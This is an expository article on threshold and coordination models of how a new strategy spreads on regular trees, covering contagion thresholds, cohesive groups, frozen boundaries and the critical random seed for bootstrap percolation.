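# Competing strategies with adoption thresholds on regular trees: when a new strategy spreads, stalls or coexists with the old one

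## The game, the network and the switching rule

In threshold models of adoption, each agent in a network adopts a new technology, convention or habit only after enough of its neighbours have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the best-known version in 1978, for a crowd in which everyone watches everyone else. Economists later derived the thresholds from payoffs, and probabilists studied nearly the same process under the name bootstrap percolation. The outcome on an arbitrary network is usually hard to work out without a simulation. On a regular tree, where every agent has the same number of neighbours and the links form no loops, exact calculation can often show whether the new strategy spreads, stalls or coexists with the old one.

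### From payoffs to a threshold

An engineer exchanges drawings with four colleagues in an office that has long used file format A. A newer format, B, is better, but the two are incompatible, and the engineer must use the same one with all four colleagues. Easley and Kleinberg (2010) point out in *Cascading Behavior in Networks* that someone like this may care more about compatibility with direct collaborators than about which technology is most popular overall.

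Game theorists treat this as a coordination game that each agent plays with all its neighbours at once, using the same strategy with each. *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (Lelarge, 2010) uses a version in which two neighbours who both play A earn q each, two who both play B earn 1 − q each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing, with q between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent has z neighbours, of whom n play B. Playing A earns q on each of z − n links, and playing B earns 1 − q on each of n links. B therefore pays better when

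(1 − q)n > q(z − n), which simplifies to n > qz.

B is an agent's better reply when more than a share q of its neighbours play B. This share q is the agent's relative threshold. If q is below one half, an agent who thinks each neighbour is equally likely to play either strategy will choose B, and game theorists call B risk dominant.

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, showed that these payoffs cover every symmetric two-strategy game in which matching a neighbour beats mismatching. In such a game, q is the loss from playing B against an A-player, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from playing A against a B-player. If a pair on the old format (A) earns 2 each, a pair on the new one (B) earns 3 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing, then q = 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4.

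Let m be the smallest whole number of B-playing neighbours at which an agent switches to B. With z = 4 and q = 0.35, qz is 1.4, so m = 2, and the engineer changes format once two of the four colleagues have.

Because the number of neighbours required, m, is rounded up to a whole number, a change in q can leave behaviour unchanged. When z = 4, every q between 0.25 and 0.5 gives m = 2, so an improvement to format B that lowers q from 0.45 to 0.30 changes nobody's behaviour, while a further drop to 0.24 makes one neighbour using B enough for an agent to switch. Rounding also makes the required share of neighbours vary unevenly with degree. At q = 0.35, an agent with three neighbours needs two of them (67 per cent), an agent with five also needs two (40 per cent), and an agent with six needs three (50 per cent).

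A tie can occur when qz is a whole number. With z = 4 and q = 0.25, one neighbour on B gives the two strategies equal payoffs. Giving the tie to B makes m = 1, and giving it to A makes m = 2. Morris gives the tie to the new strategy, and so do Easley and Kleinberg, who call that strategy A. Como, Rossi and Fagnani (2018), in *Threshold models of cascades in large-scale networks*, and Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, do the same, while Lelarge gives the tie to the old strategy. The choice makes no difference for almost every q, and any stated value of m already accounts for it.

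That last point fails under two other conventions for ties, both from work on majority voting, where q is one half. In *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*, Goel and Sah (2026) let an agent keep its current opinion at a tie. An agent with four neighbours then switches only if at least three of them use the other strategy, much as if switching reduced its payoff. In *Majority dynamics on trees and the dynamic cavity method*, Kanoria and Montanari (2009) use a coin toss to decide ties.

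Playing B when at least m neighbours do is a best response, meaning the strategy with the highest payoff given what the neighbours are doing now. The rule is short-sighted because the agent ignores what the neighbours will do next. A Nash equilibrium is a pattern of strategies in which every agent is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. Everyone on A is an equilibrium, and so is everyone on B. There can also be equilibria in which some agents play A and others play B. With z = 4 and m = 2, each B-player needs at least two neighbours on B, and each A-player can have at most one. An endless line of B-players running through a tree of A-players meets both conditions, because each B-player has two neighbours on the line and each A-player has at most one.

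### The infinite tree and its finite substitutes

A regular tree of degree z is an infinite network without loops in which every agent has z neighbours. Physicists call it a Bethe lattice. Any agent can be chosen as the root, and the others then fall into generations. The root has z children, and every other agent has one parent and z − 1 children.

Exact calculation is possible because the tree has no loops. Removing one agent splits the tree into z separate pieces, so events in one piece can affect another only through that agent. If the first adopters are chosen independently at random, then as long as the agent stays on A, its neighbours' decisions are independent and their probabilities multiply.

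A large finite tree, which physicists call a Cayley tree, is a poor approximation to the infinite one because many of its agents are leaves, the agents in the last generation, who have only one neighbour each. With z = 3, the generations after the root hold 3, 6, 12, 24 agents and so on, so after ten generations the tree has 3,070 agents, of whom 1,536 are leaves. As more generations are added, the share of leaves tends to (z − 2)/(z − 1), which is one half for z = 3 and two thirds for z = 4. Ostilli (2011) adds in *Cayley Trees and Bethe Lattices, a concise analysis for mathematicians and physicists* that a finite tree of N agents always has N − 1 links, so the average agent has slightly fewer than two neighbours whatever the nominal degree.

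In a finite tree with z = 4, about two thirds of the population are leaves, which have only one neighbour each. If everyone needs m = 2 neighbours on B to switch, a leaf that starts on A can never adopt B. If the leaves instead follow the share rule with q = 0.35, each copies its parent. In both cases, the edge of the tree determines most of the result. The edge has the same effect in the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. Ostilli shows that on a finite tree, however large, the model does not magnetise spontaneously at any positive temperature, whereas on the infinite tree with z above 2 it does so below a critical temperature.

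Random regular graphs are finite and have no boundary. The construction gives each of N agents z loose ends, joins the loose ends in random pairs, and starts again if any agent is linked to itself or linked more than once to another agent. The graph contains loops, but very few short ones. With z = 4, a large graph has about 4.5 triangles on average, regardless of N. The network around most agents is therefore a tree for many steps, and *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) describes the Bethe lattice as the limit that these graphs approach as they grow. Some authors now call the random regular graph itself a "Bethe lattice", so the meaning of the term depends on the paper.

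### Choices to make before calculating

Besides the payoffs and the network, the process also depends on whether agents who adopt B can return to A. Adoption is permanent if they never return, and reversible if they keep comparing the two strategies and may switch back.

Permanent and reversible adoption differ only when some of the first adopters, who make up the seed, abandon B. If the whole seed always keeps B, no other agent that adopts B will want to leave it, because its number of B-playing neighbours cannot have fallen since it switched. Como and colleagues proved that permanent adoption follows exactly the same path as reversible adoption in which every member of the seed has a threshold of zero.

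On a tree with m = 1 and one first adopter, B reaches everyone if adoption is permanent. But if agents, including the first adopter, can reconsider and all move at once, the adopter's neighbours take up B at the first step while the adopter, who had no neighbour on B, goes back to A. From then on, every agent that B has reached alternates between the strategies. Lelarge describes a similar oscillation on another network and notes that it can be avoided simply by starting with two adjacent adopters, since each then has a neighbour on B and keeps using it.

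Agents may revise their strategies all at once, in discrete steps, or one at a time in random order, which resembles continuous time in a large population. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, notes that the two procedures can lead to different outcomes. If adoption is permanent, the outcome is the same under both, because an agent with m neighbours on B today will still have them when its turn comes. The order then affects only how fast B spreads.

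Under reversible adoption, the order of revision can matter a good deal. If alternate generations of a tree start on B and the rest on A, every agent has only neighbours of the opposite kind. Under simultaneous revision, all of them switch at every step, for ever. Morris gives the same example for agents on a line. *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks* (2012) shows that on any finite network, simultaneous best responses always end in either a resting state or an alternation between two states, whatever the thresholds or the starting pattern. Revision one at a time breaks up the flipping pattern, because the first agent to switch joins its neighbours while they stay where they are.

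The last choice is the seed. Morris asks whether some finite group, which is a zero share of an infinite population, can convert the rest. *Bootstrap percolation on infinite trees and non-amenable groups*, by Balogh, Peres and Pete, instead starts each agent on B independently with probability p. For any positive p, this random seed contains infinitely many agents and includes a copy of every finite group somewhere in the tree. So if one finite group can convert the whole tree, any positive p is enough too. The converse does not follow, and a strategy that no finite group can spread may still take over from a large enough random start.

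The process is monotone under all of these options, meaning that adding B-players at the start never produces fewer B-players later. If the process is run twice, the second time with some extra agents on B, anyone who has m neighbours on B in the first run has at least m in the second. So after one step everyone on B in the first run is also on B in the second, and the same argument applies to every later step. If agents revise in random order, both runs must use the same order. Kanoria and Montanari note that the process is still monotone when coin tosses settle ties, provided the tosses in the two runs match.

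Monotonicity compares two starting states at the same date. It does not imply that the share of B rises over time, as the flipping pattern shows. It also depends on the payoffs, since among agents who preferred to differ from their neighbours, an extra adopter could drive others away from B. Where monotonicity holds, it orders the equilibria. If everyone starts on A except agents who play B unconditionally, adoption runs until it reaches an equilibrium. Dall'Asta calls this the minimal equilibrium because no other equilibrium has fewer agents on B.

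### Reading fixed points off a curve

On a tree, one number can often stand in for the whole network. The usual choice is the edge probability h, the probability that a neighbour comes to play B while the agent looking at it still plays A. A simplified case shows how to use it. Take z = 4 and m = 2, and suppose that each agent pays attention only to its three children, so that influence travels up the tree and never down. If each child plays B with probability h, the probability that at least two of the three do is

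φ(h) = 3h²(1 − h) + h³ = 3h² − 2h³.

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two children can be on B, and the second covers the case in which all three children are. If h is the share on B at one step, φ(h) is the share at the next. Como and colleagues proved that a recursion of this kind closely approximates the share of adopters on almost all large random networks with one-way influence, even when agents can switch back. Granovetter's crowd model uses an equation of the same form, with the distribution of thresholds in place of φ.

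We can see how B's share changes by plotting φ(h) against h and adding the diagonal, the line on which the next share equals the present one. B's share rises where the curve lies above the diagonal and falls where it lies below. Where the two cross, the share stays the same, so that value is a fixed point. To trace a path, we go vertically from the starting share to the curve, horizontally to the diagonal, vertically to the curve again, and so on.

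This curve meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1. From a start of 0.4, the share falls to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197 and 0.101 on its way to zero. From 0.6, it rises to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803 and 0.899 on its way to one. The system is bistable because 0 and 1 are both stable. The point 1/2 is unstable, and the share falls to zero from any start below it and rises to one from any start above it.

The stability of a fixed point can also be found without tracing, from the slope of the curve at the crossing. The fixed point is stable if the slope is below one and unstable if it is above one. At 1/2 the slope is 1.5, so each step multiplies a small departure by about 1.5 and the share moves away. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so a small departure almost disappears in one step. Because the curve never decreases, its slope is never negative, and the share cannot overshoot a fixed point and swing back.

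Neighbours influence each other. The method still works when adoption is permanent, because an agent still on A is affected only by what its neighbours do while it stays on A. When adoption is reversible, an agent's past choices influence its neighbours, whose choices then influence the agent, so Kanoria and Montanari had to track whole histories of choices rather than a single share.

A permanent random seed lifts the curve, because a share p of the agents plays B whatever their children do. As the curve rises, the stable crossing near zero and the unstable one above it move towards each other. At some value of p they merge, and the curve touches the diagonal there without crossing it. When p is slightly larger, this point disappears, and the share of agents playing B climbs to the next crossing instead of stopping at a low level.

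## Whether a small group of first adopters can spread

On a regular tree, a finite seed can convert everyone if m = 1 and cannot if m is 2 or more.

With m = 1 and permanent adoption, one first adopter is enough for B to spread. If z = 4, the number of agents on B grows from 1 to 5, 17, 53 and so on.

When m is 2 or more, no finite seed can spread B through the whole tree, whatever its size or placement. Adding every agent on a path between two seed members gives the smallest connected subtree containing the seed, H, which is also finite. An agent outside H has at most one neighbour in H. If it had two, the path between them through H and the path through the agent would form a loop, which a tree does not have. The first agent outside H to switch would therefore have at most one neighbour on B, but it needs at least two, so B never leaves H. The argument holds whether or not adopters can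 return to A.

B often fails even to fill H. When m = 2, two adopters convert a single agent between them. If there are two agents between them, each of those agents has only one neighbour on B, so neither switches.

We can also bound the final size of the group. Each agent who switches has at least m links to earlier adopters. If a seed of s agents grows to n, there are therefore at least m(n − s) links within the group. But n agents on a tree have at most n − 1 links among them, so

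m(n − s) ≤ n − 1, which gives n ≤ (ms − 1)/(m − 1).

A group of ten first adopters can thus grow to at most 19 agents when m = 2 and 14 when m = 3, whatever the tree's degree. Balogh and colleagues similarly count the links leading out of the group in regular networks that contain loops.

### The contagion threshold

The contagion threshold of an infinite network is the largest relative threshold q at which some finite seed can convert everyone. On a regular tree it is 1/z, because one adopting neighbor is enough to convert a node (m = 1) exactly when q is at most 1/z, if ties go to B. For z = 4 the contagion threshold is 0.25, so the newer file format, with q = 0.4, cannot spread from any finite group. It could spread only if a matched pair using it earned at least 6 instead of 3.

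The definition works only for infinite networks. On a finite one, the whole population would count as a finite seed, so the contagion threshold would always be 1, as *Diffusion of innovations in finite networks* (2019) points out. That paper instead starts with a single adopter who never gives up the new strategy, and averages the largest q at which everyone else adopts it.

Morris proved that permanent and reversible adoption give the same contagion threshold. If a finite seed converts everyone when adoption is permanent, then after some finite number of steps all the neighbours of every seed member play B. Everyone playing B at that point forms a new seed, which is larger than the original but still finite. If all its members can reconsider, none of them switches back, because the original members have only B-playing neighbours and the others have at least as many B-playing neighbours as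 when they switched.

### Cohesive groups

Morris's theory covers any connected infinite network in which there is some limit on the number of neighbours an agent can have. It uses cohesion to measure how much a group of agents keeps to itself. A group is p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the group, so its cohesion depends on the member with the smallest share. If one person in a department has six of ten contacts inside it and everyone else has nine of ten, the department is only 0.6-cohesive.

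Suppose that everyone in a group plays A, and that more than a fraction 1 − q of each member's neighbours are also in the group. Then less than a fraction q of each member's neighbours are outside it. Even if everyone outside plays B, no member gains by switching first, so the group keeps playing A forever.

B cannot spread from any finite seed if every such seed leaves a group like this untouched, and Morris showed that this is the only obstacle. He proved that the contagion threshold is the smallest p such that, whichever finite set of agents we remove, the remaining agents include an infinite (1 − p)-cohesive group.

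If no finite seed can convert everyone to B, blocking groups must exist. Once permanent adoption has run its course from a finite seed, everyone still on A has less than a share q of their neighbours on B, and so more than a share 1 − q still on A. These holdouts therefore form a cohesive group. If there were only finitely many of them, adding them to the seed would give a finite seed that converts everyone, contradicting the assumption. So every finite seed leaves infinitely many holdouts.

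On a tree, cohesive groups are easy to find. Removing any link splits the tree into two branches. In each branch, the agent at the cut has z − 1 of its z neighbours in the branch and everyone else has all z, so the branch is (z − 1)/z-cohesive. Any finite group of first adopters leaves some whole branch without adopters, and that branch keeps the old strategy whenever q is above 1/z. On an arbitrary network, Como and colleagues note that it is computationally hard to find a cohesive group whose complement is cohesive enough for the two to form an equilibrium.

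Balogh and colleagues define a "fort" as a connected group whose members each have at most m − 1 neighbours outside it. B fails to reach everyone exactly when the agents who start on A include a fort. On a regular tree with m between 2 and z − 1, all forts are infinite, because any finite group has a member with at least z − 1 neighbours outside it, enough to convert that member once they play B. A finite pocket of A-players surrounded by B therefore cannot last, which also simplifies the calculation for randomly placed seeds.

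### Why no network exceeds one half

Morris also proved, by counting the links between B-players and A-players, that no contagion threshold is above 1/2. If q is above 1/2, an agent who switches to B already has more than half its neighbours on B. Switching removes its links to those neighbours from the count and adds its links to A-players, which are fewer, so the count falls by at least one with each adoption. The count starts finite and cannot go below zero, so only finitely many agents ever switch.

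For example, if a network has ten first adopters, everyone has four neighbours and m = 3, then at most 40 links join the adopters to A-players. Each further adoption reduces the number of these links by at least two, so at most 20 more agents can adopt. On a tree, by the earlier bound, at most four more can.

A risk-dominant strategy (q below 1/2) can still fail to spread from a finite seed, because many networks have a contagion threshold below 1/2 and q may be above it.

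### Lines, grids and trees

The line reaches the maximum of 1/2. When q is just below 1/2, one neighbour using B is enough to make a node switch, so B spreads in both directions from two adjacent adopters.

The square grid with four neighbours has a contagion threshold of 1/4, the same as the tree with z = 4. With m = 2, B cannot leave the smallest rectangle containing the seed, because an agent outside a rectangle has at most one neighbour in it. Within the rectangle, B can still spread much further than on a tree. Ten first adopters on the diagonal of a ten-by-ten square lead all 100 agents in it to adopt B, whereas ten first adopters on the tree lead to at most 19 adopters in total. If the first adopters are scattered at random, B fills the grid at m = 2 whenever they make up any positive share of agents, which is not true of the tree.

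The contagion threshold is 1/4 on the tree where each agent has four neighbours, but it can be higher on other networks with the same number of neighbours. *A note on general epidemic region for infinite regular graphs* (Yu and Choi, 2019) describes a "thick line" in which agents stand in columns of z/2 and each is linked to everyone in the two adjacent columns. With z = 4, each column holds two agents. If both agents in one column adopt B, everyone in the adjacent columns has two neighbours on B, so at m = 2 this seed of two converts the whole network. No finite seed can do this on the tree with the same z and m.

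The last column of the table gives the smallest ratio of the payoff from matching on B to the payoff from matching on A at which B can spread from some finite seed. Mismatched pairs earn nothing, and a node chooses B when both strategies give it the same payoff.

| Network | Neighbours | Contagion threshold | Payoff needed on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Thick line | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
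| Square grid | 4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| Square grid with diagonals | 8 | 3/8 | 1.67 |
| Regular tree | 4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| Regular tree | 8 | 1/8 | 7 |

Going from four neighbours to eight helps B spread on the grid but hinders it on the tree. When B approaches an agent on a tree from a finite seed, only one of the agent's neighbours lies on the side B is coming from. Any neighbours we add are further out, so the share playing B falls from 1/4 to 1/8. On the grid, some of the added diagonal links lead back towards the seed, so for an agent facing a long, straight front of B-players, the share rises from 1/4 to 3/8. Morris shows that the contagion threshold approaches 1/2 as the grid neighbourhoods get wider still.

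Morris gives two conditions that together put the contagion threshold close to 1/2. The first is low neighbour growth, meaning that the number of agents within k steps grows more slowly than exponentially in k. The second is that agents far from the seed all have roughly the same share of their neighbours nearer to it. The tree with z = 4 and the grid both have a threshold of 1/4, but for different reasons. The tree meets the second condition exactly but fails the first, since each generation is z − 1 times as large as the last. The grid has low neighbour growth, but its agents differ in how many of their neighbours are nearer the seed. The agents at a given distance from a starting point form a diamond, and those along its sides have two neighbours nearer the centre, while the four at the corners have only one.

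Fast growth in the number of agents within reach matters less if most links are local. Morris takes a line on which each agent interacts with everyone up to r places away, and adds the links of a tree, at most three per agent. With r = 50, the contagion threshold is at least 50/103, or about 0.49, even though the number of agents within reach grows exponentially. This is relevant to real acquaintance networks, where reach seems to grow fast. Morris cites Stanley Milgram's 1967 finding that the median distance between two randomly chosen Americans was five steps. If the population had stood in a circle, with each person knowing the nearest 250 people on each side, the median distance would have been about 200,000 steps.

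Slow growth does not guarantee a high contagion threshold either. In a chain of nine-person groups where everyone knows the other eight people in their group and one person in each adjacent group, the number of people within a given number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The contagion threshold is still 1/10, as on a tree where everyone has ten neighbours, because any two adjacent groups form a 0.9-cohesive block.

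*Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, 2026) connects Morris's result to amenability, roughly the property that a network divides into communities with few links between them. In its model, agents choose between two equally good actions and can communicate only within a fixed distance. They can coordinate almost perfectly if and only if the network is amenable. A regular tree with z of 3 or more is not amenable, because a connected group of n agents always has (z − 2)n + 2 links leading out. For z = 4, that is more than two per member, however large the group. But the chain of nine-person groups is amenable and still resists contagion, so amenability is only a rough guide to whether a new strategy can spread from a finite seed.

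No infinite network where everyone has z neighbours has a lower contagion threshold than the tree, because at q = 1/z one neighbour playing B is enough to make an agent switch on any such network. Yu and Choi proved that the tree is also the hardest network for B to spread on when agents can use both strategies by giving up some payoff. They found that a regular network is just as resistant if it contains just one complete branch of the tree.

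### A boundary that does not move

Even an infinite group of B-players may make no progress on a tree. For example, the link between two neighbours, u and v, divides the tree into two sides. If everyone on u's side starts with B and everyone on v's side starts with A, B may not spread across the link when everyone reconsiders.

Agent u has z − 1 neighbours on B and keeps B if m is at most z − 1. Agent v has one neighbour on B and keeps A if m is at least 2. Every other agent plays the same strategy as all its neighbours, so it has no reason to change. So for every m from 2 to z − 1, no agent switches, and half the tree stays on each strategy.

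With z = 4, the boundary is frozen at m = 2 and m = 3, that is, for 0.25 < q ≤ 0.75. At q = 0.26, a matched pair on B earns almost three times as much as a matched pair on A, but v does not switch because three of its four neighbours are on A. At q = 0.74, the payoffs are nearly reversed, and u still keeps B.

Outside this range the boundary moves. If m = 1, v switches to B, its children follow, and B takes over the other half. If m = z and adoption is reversible, u returns to A, its remaining neighbours follow, and A takes over instead. On a line, where z = 2, the range from 2 to z − 1 is empty, so a boundary between the two strategies always moves.

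The frozen boundary illustrates a general test in Morris's paper. A network has an equilibrium with both strategies in use exactly when it contains two non-overlapping groups, one q-cohesive and the other (1 − q)-cohesive. Morris used this test to prove that networks with low neighbour growth have a mixed equilibrium for every q between the contagion threshold and one minus that threshold. The proof does not apply to the tree, which lacks low neighbour growth, but splitting the tree into two groups at one link gives a mixed equilibrium over the same range of q. The tree can also be split at many links, so it has many mixed equilibria, though occasional mistakes by agents can shift the boundaries.

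### Pivotal players

On networks where degrees differ, a small seed can succeed with the help of agents who need only one neighbour on B. At a given q, these are the agents with fewer than 1/q neighbours. In the large random networks Lelarge studies, the pivotal players are the members of the largest connected group made up only of these agents. If adoption is permanent and any pivotal player takes up B, all the others eventually do too.

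A single adopter can set off a cascade if the pivotal players make up a positive share of the network. Suppose B reaches an agent along a random link. If the agent needs only one neighbour on B to adopt it, the agent would pass B on along all its other links, which number its degree minus one. If it needs more than one, it would pass B on along none. Cascades are possible if the average number of links along which such an agent would pass B on is above one.

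Suppose that eight ninths of the agents have three neighbours, the rest have four, and q = 0.3. Only agents with three neighbours switch after one neighbour does. A random link leads to such an agent with probability 6/7, and that agent can pass B to two others, so each link that carries B leads to 12/7 more on average. This exceeds 1, so a cascade can start. The contagion threshold of this random network is 1/3. Lelarge also draws an infinite network with the same mix of degrees but a contagion threshold of only 1/4, so the threshold depends on how the links are arranged as well as how many each agent has.

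All agents on a regular graph have the same degree, z, so either all of them would switch after one neighbour does or none would. If q is below 1/z, the average count is z − 1. A large random regular graph with z of 3 or more is almost certainly connected, so every agent is pivotal and one permanent adopter converts the whole population. If q is above 1/z, the count is zero and no agents are pivotal. The contagion threshold is therefore 1/z, as on the infinite tree. At z = 3 the threshold is 1/3, the highest value Lelarge finds for any random network of this kind with a giant connected component.

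Lelarge showed that above the contagion threshold, first adopters picked at random cannot start a cascade if they are a vanishing share of the network. This result does not cover adopters chosen by someone who knows the network. The confinement proof does not cover them either, because a finite random regular graph has cycles, which let an agent outside a connected seed have two neighbours inside it.

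## The final share when first adopters are scattered at random

A random seed can sometimes take over a regular tree when m is 2 or more, although no finite seed can. If each agent starts on B independently with probability p and adoption is permanent, then with four neighbours and m = 2, a seed of 10 per cent grows to about 22 per cent and stops, while a seed of 11.2 per cent converts everyone. The critical seed, the share of first adopters above which everyone ends on B, is 1/9 in this case.

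*Marketing in a random network* (Amini, Draief and Lelarge, 2008) works through this calculation for the coordination game. Its example is a company promoting a new instant messenger. The company cannot identify influential people because it cannot see its customers' social network, so it persuades a random share of the population instead.

### Two equations

As before, h is the probability that a given neighbour of an agent still playing A comes to play B while the agent stays on A.

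A neighbour may have started on B, which has probability p. Otherwise it started on A and adopted B because at least m of its own neighbours had. It has z neighbours, but one of them is the agent we began with, who is still on A and gives no help, so only the other z − 1 count. Each of those sits at the top of a branch just like the neighbour's own and therefore adopts with the same probability h. They adopt independently, because the branches never meet. This gives

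h = p + (1 − p) · P[Bin(z − 1, h) ≥ m],

where Bin(n, h) is the number of B-players among n agents who each play B independently with probability h.

The agent we began with can get help from all z of its neighbours. The probability that it ends on B, which is also the share of the population that does, is

final share = p + (1 − p) · P[Bin(z, h) ≥ m].

The final share is usually larger than h, because h is calculated as if each agent's parent were still on A. An agent with m − 1 children on B will switch if its parent adopts first, so it can add to the final share even though it isn't counted in h.

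To justify treating the neighbours as independent, Amini and colleagues replace each one with a copy that behaves as if the agent never leaves A. The copy and the neighbour behave identically until the agent switches, and after that any difference between them no longer affects the agent. Biskup and Schonmann (2009), in *Metastable behavior for bootstrap percolation on regular trees*, extend the argument from one agent to any finite connected group. Dall'Asta gives each direction of each link its own h, which makes the method exact on any tree, regular or not.

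The equation for h can have several roots, one of which is always h = 1. The smallest root describes the outcome, as we can see by following the process round by round. In round zero h equals p, and putting each value into the right-hand side gives the next. The values never fall, because nobody leaves B. They also cannot pass a root, because the right-hand side increases with h and equals the root when h is at the root. Every root is at least p, so h starts at or below all of them and rises to the smallest. The larger roots describe equilibria with more B-players, which this process does not reach on its own.

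### Three neighbours: a gradual takeover

With z = 3 and m = 2, a neighbour who starts on A has two children and needs both of them on B. The equation becomes

h = p + (1 − p)h²,

whose roots are 1 and p/(1 − p). The second is the smaller one as long as p is below 1/2.

For p = 0.20, h is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The chance that at least two of three neighbours play B is 3h² − 2h³, or about 0.156, so the final share is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.156 = 0.325. The first adopters therefore lead another 12.5 per cent of the population to adopt B.

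A seed of 0.30 gives a final share of 0.576, a seed of 0.40 gives 0.844, and a seed of 0.49 gives 0.998. At p = 1/2 the root p/(1 − p) reaches 1 and everyone adopts. The final share rises continuously with the seed, and just below the critical seed the share that never adopts is about 24(1/2 − p)².

### Four neighbours: a jump

With z = 4 and m = 2, a neighbour needs two of its three children on B, and

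h = p + (1 − p)(3h² − 2h³).

Without a seed, this is the S-shaped curve that meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1. Dividing out the root at 1 leaves a quadratic, 2(1 − p)h² − (1 − p)h + p = 0, with roots

h = [1 ± √(1 − 8p/(1 − p))]/4.

For p = 0.10 the square root is exactly 1/3, so the two roots are 1/6 and 1/3, and the process stops at 1/6. The chance that at least two of four neighbours play B is then 171/1296, or 0.132, and the final share is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.132 = 0.219.

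As p rises, the smallest root moves up and the middle one moves down. They meet at h = 1/4 when 8p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/9. For any larger p, the quadratic has no real root, and h rises to 1.

| Seed (p) | Smallest root | Middle root | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.069 |
| 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.219 |
| 0.11 | 0.224 | 0.277 | 0.304 |
| 1/9 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.344 |
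| 0.112 | none | none | 1 |

At the critical seed, B stops at 34.4 per cent of the population, but with a slightly larger seed it reaches everyone. A company that tested seeds of 5 and 10 per cent would see B reach 7 and 22 per cent, and would have little reason to expect that adding 1.2 points to the larger seed would be enough for B to take the whole market.

We can interpret the middle root by cutting the tree off at a distant generation and fixing the strategies of the agents there. Each of them plays B permanently with probability b, while p stays at 0.10 for everyone else. The same equation then gives each generation's h from that of the generation outside it, starting from b instead of p. If b is below 1/3, h settles near 1/6 well before the centre, as it would without the boundary. If b is above 1/3, the centre almost certainly adopts B, however far away the boundary is. The infinite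 tree has no such boundary, so h stays below the middle root.

Just above the critical seed, B reaches everyone, but slowly, because the curve passes very close to the diagonal near h = 1/4 and each round adds little there. Biskup and Schonmann proved that the delay grows in proportion to one over the square root of the difference between p and the critical seed. For z = 4 and m = 2, their formula gives about 2.96/√(p − 1/9) rounds. At p = 0.12 that is 31 rounds. Iterating the equation gives nearly the same delay, with h passing 0.4 after 22 rounds and exceeding 0.98 by round 30. At p = 0.112 the delay is about 100 rounds.

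However long B is delayed near the critical level, its final climb takes only a few rounds. Biskup and Schonmann suspect that the climb is triggered by some event about as many links away as the delay has rounds, but they could not identify the event.

### Calculating the critical seed

For other degrees and thresholds the roots rarely have such a simple form, but we can find the critical seed without them. Write R for P[Bin(z − 1, h) ≥ m]. Instead of fixing p and solving for h, choose a value of h and ask which seed would make it a root. Rearranging h = p + (1 − p)R gives

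p = (h − R)/(1 − R).

The critical seed is the largest value of this expression for 0 ≤ h < 1, because for any larger p the equation has no root below 1. For z = 4 and m = 2, the expression simplifies to h(1 − 2h)/[(1 − h)(1 + 2h)], whose maximum is 1/9, at h = 1/4.

Bradonjić and Saniee (2018), in *Bootstrap Percolation on Periodic Trees*, find the same point by requiring the curve to touch the diagonal, so that its height is h and its slope is 1. At p = 1/9 and h = 1/4, the slope is (8/9) × 6 × (1/4) × (3/4) = 1.

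| Neighbours (z) | Threshold (m) | Critical seed | Final share just below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | close to 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.111 | 0.344 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.667 | close to 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.051 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.275 | 0.587 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.750 | close to 1 |

The table leaves out the two extremes, m = 1 and m = z. With m = 1, any positive seed converts everyone. With m = z, an agent switches to B only if all its neighbours are on B, so two adjacent agents who both start on A never switch, and full adoption requires p = 1.

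At a fixed threshold m, having more neighbours makes adoption much easier, because each agent is more likely to have at least m neighbours on B. With 21 neighbours and m = 2, the critical seed is about 0.0014, or one agent in 730. Balogh and colleagues show that for m = 2 the critical seed approaches 1/[2(z − 1)²] as the number of neighbours z grows.

If the payoffs stay fixed instead, m rises with z. In the file-format example, where q = 0.4, the critical seed is 0.5 with three neighbours, 0.111 with four, and 0.165 with six. With five neighbours, qz is exactly 2, so the critical seed is 0.051 if ties go to B and 0.275 if they go to A. Balogh and colleagues proved that as the degree grows, the critical seed tends to m/z, which here approaches 0.4. Agents with very many neighbours all see almost the same share of B, so B spreads only if the share of first adopters alone exceeds the relative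 threshold.

Amini and colleagues also let the company pay each adopter a bonus r. In the file-format example with four neighbours, an agent switches when the number of neighbours on B exceeds (8 − r)/5. Without a bonus, (8 − r)/5 is 1.6, so m = 2. Any bonus up to 3 leaves m at 2 and the critical seed at 1/9. A bonus slightly above 3 lowers m to 1, and then any positive seed is enough. A company that can afford a bonus of only 2 would do better to spend the money on a larger seed.

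The tree result also extends to random regular graphs, where the expected final share converges to the value from the two equations as the graph grows. The local argument covers only a fixed number of rounds, so the proof uses a theorem by Balogh and Pittel (2007) for the final state.

### Why some transitions jump

The holdouts explain why the final share rises smoothly to 1 when m = z − 1 and jumps when m is between 2 and z − 2. Let v = 1 − h be the probability that an agent's neighbour never adopts while the agent stays on A. To hold out, the neighbour must start on A, and at least z − m of its z − 1 children must hold out too.

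When m = z − 1, one holdout child is enough. If v is small, the chance of having one is about (z − 1)v, so holdouts can become arbitrarily rare and still sustain one another. They form infinite lines through the tree, and an agent on such a line always has two neighbours on A. Each A-player has on average (z − 1)(1 − p) children who start on A, and the lines can continue for ever only if this average is above one. The critical seed is therefore 1 − 1/(z − 1), which is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 for z = 3, 4 and 5.

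With z = 4 and m = 2, a holdout needs at least two of its three children to be holdouts. If the probability v that a child is a holdout is small, the chance of this is about 3v², which is far less than v. Holdouts therefore cannot persist when they are rare, so v is either zero or well above it. As the seed grows, v falls to 3/4 at the critical seed and then drops straight to zero.

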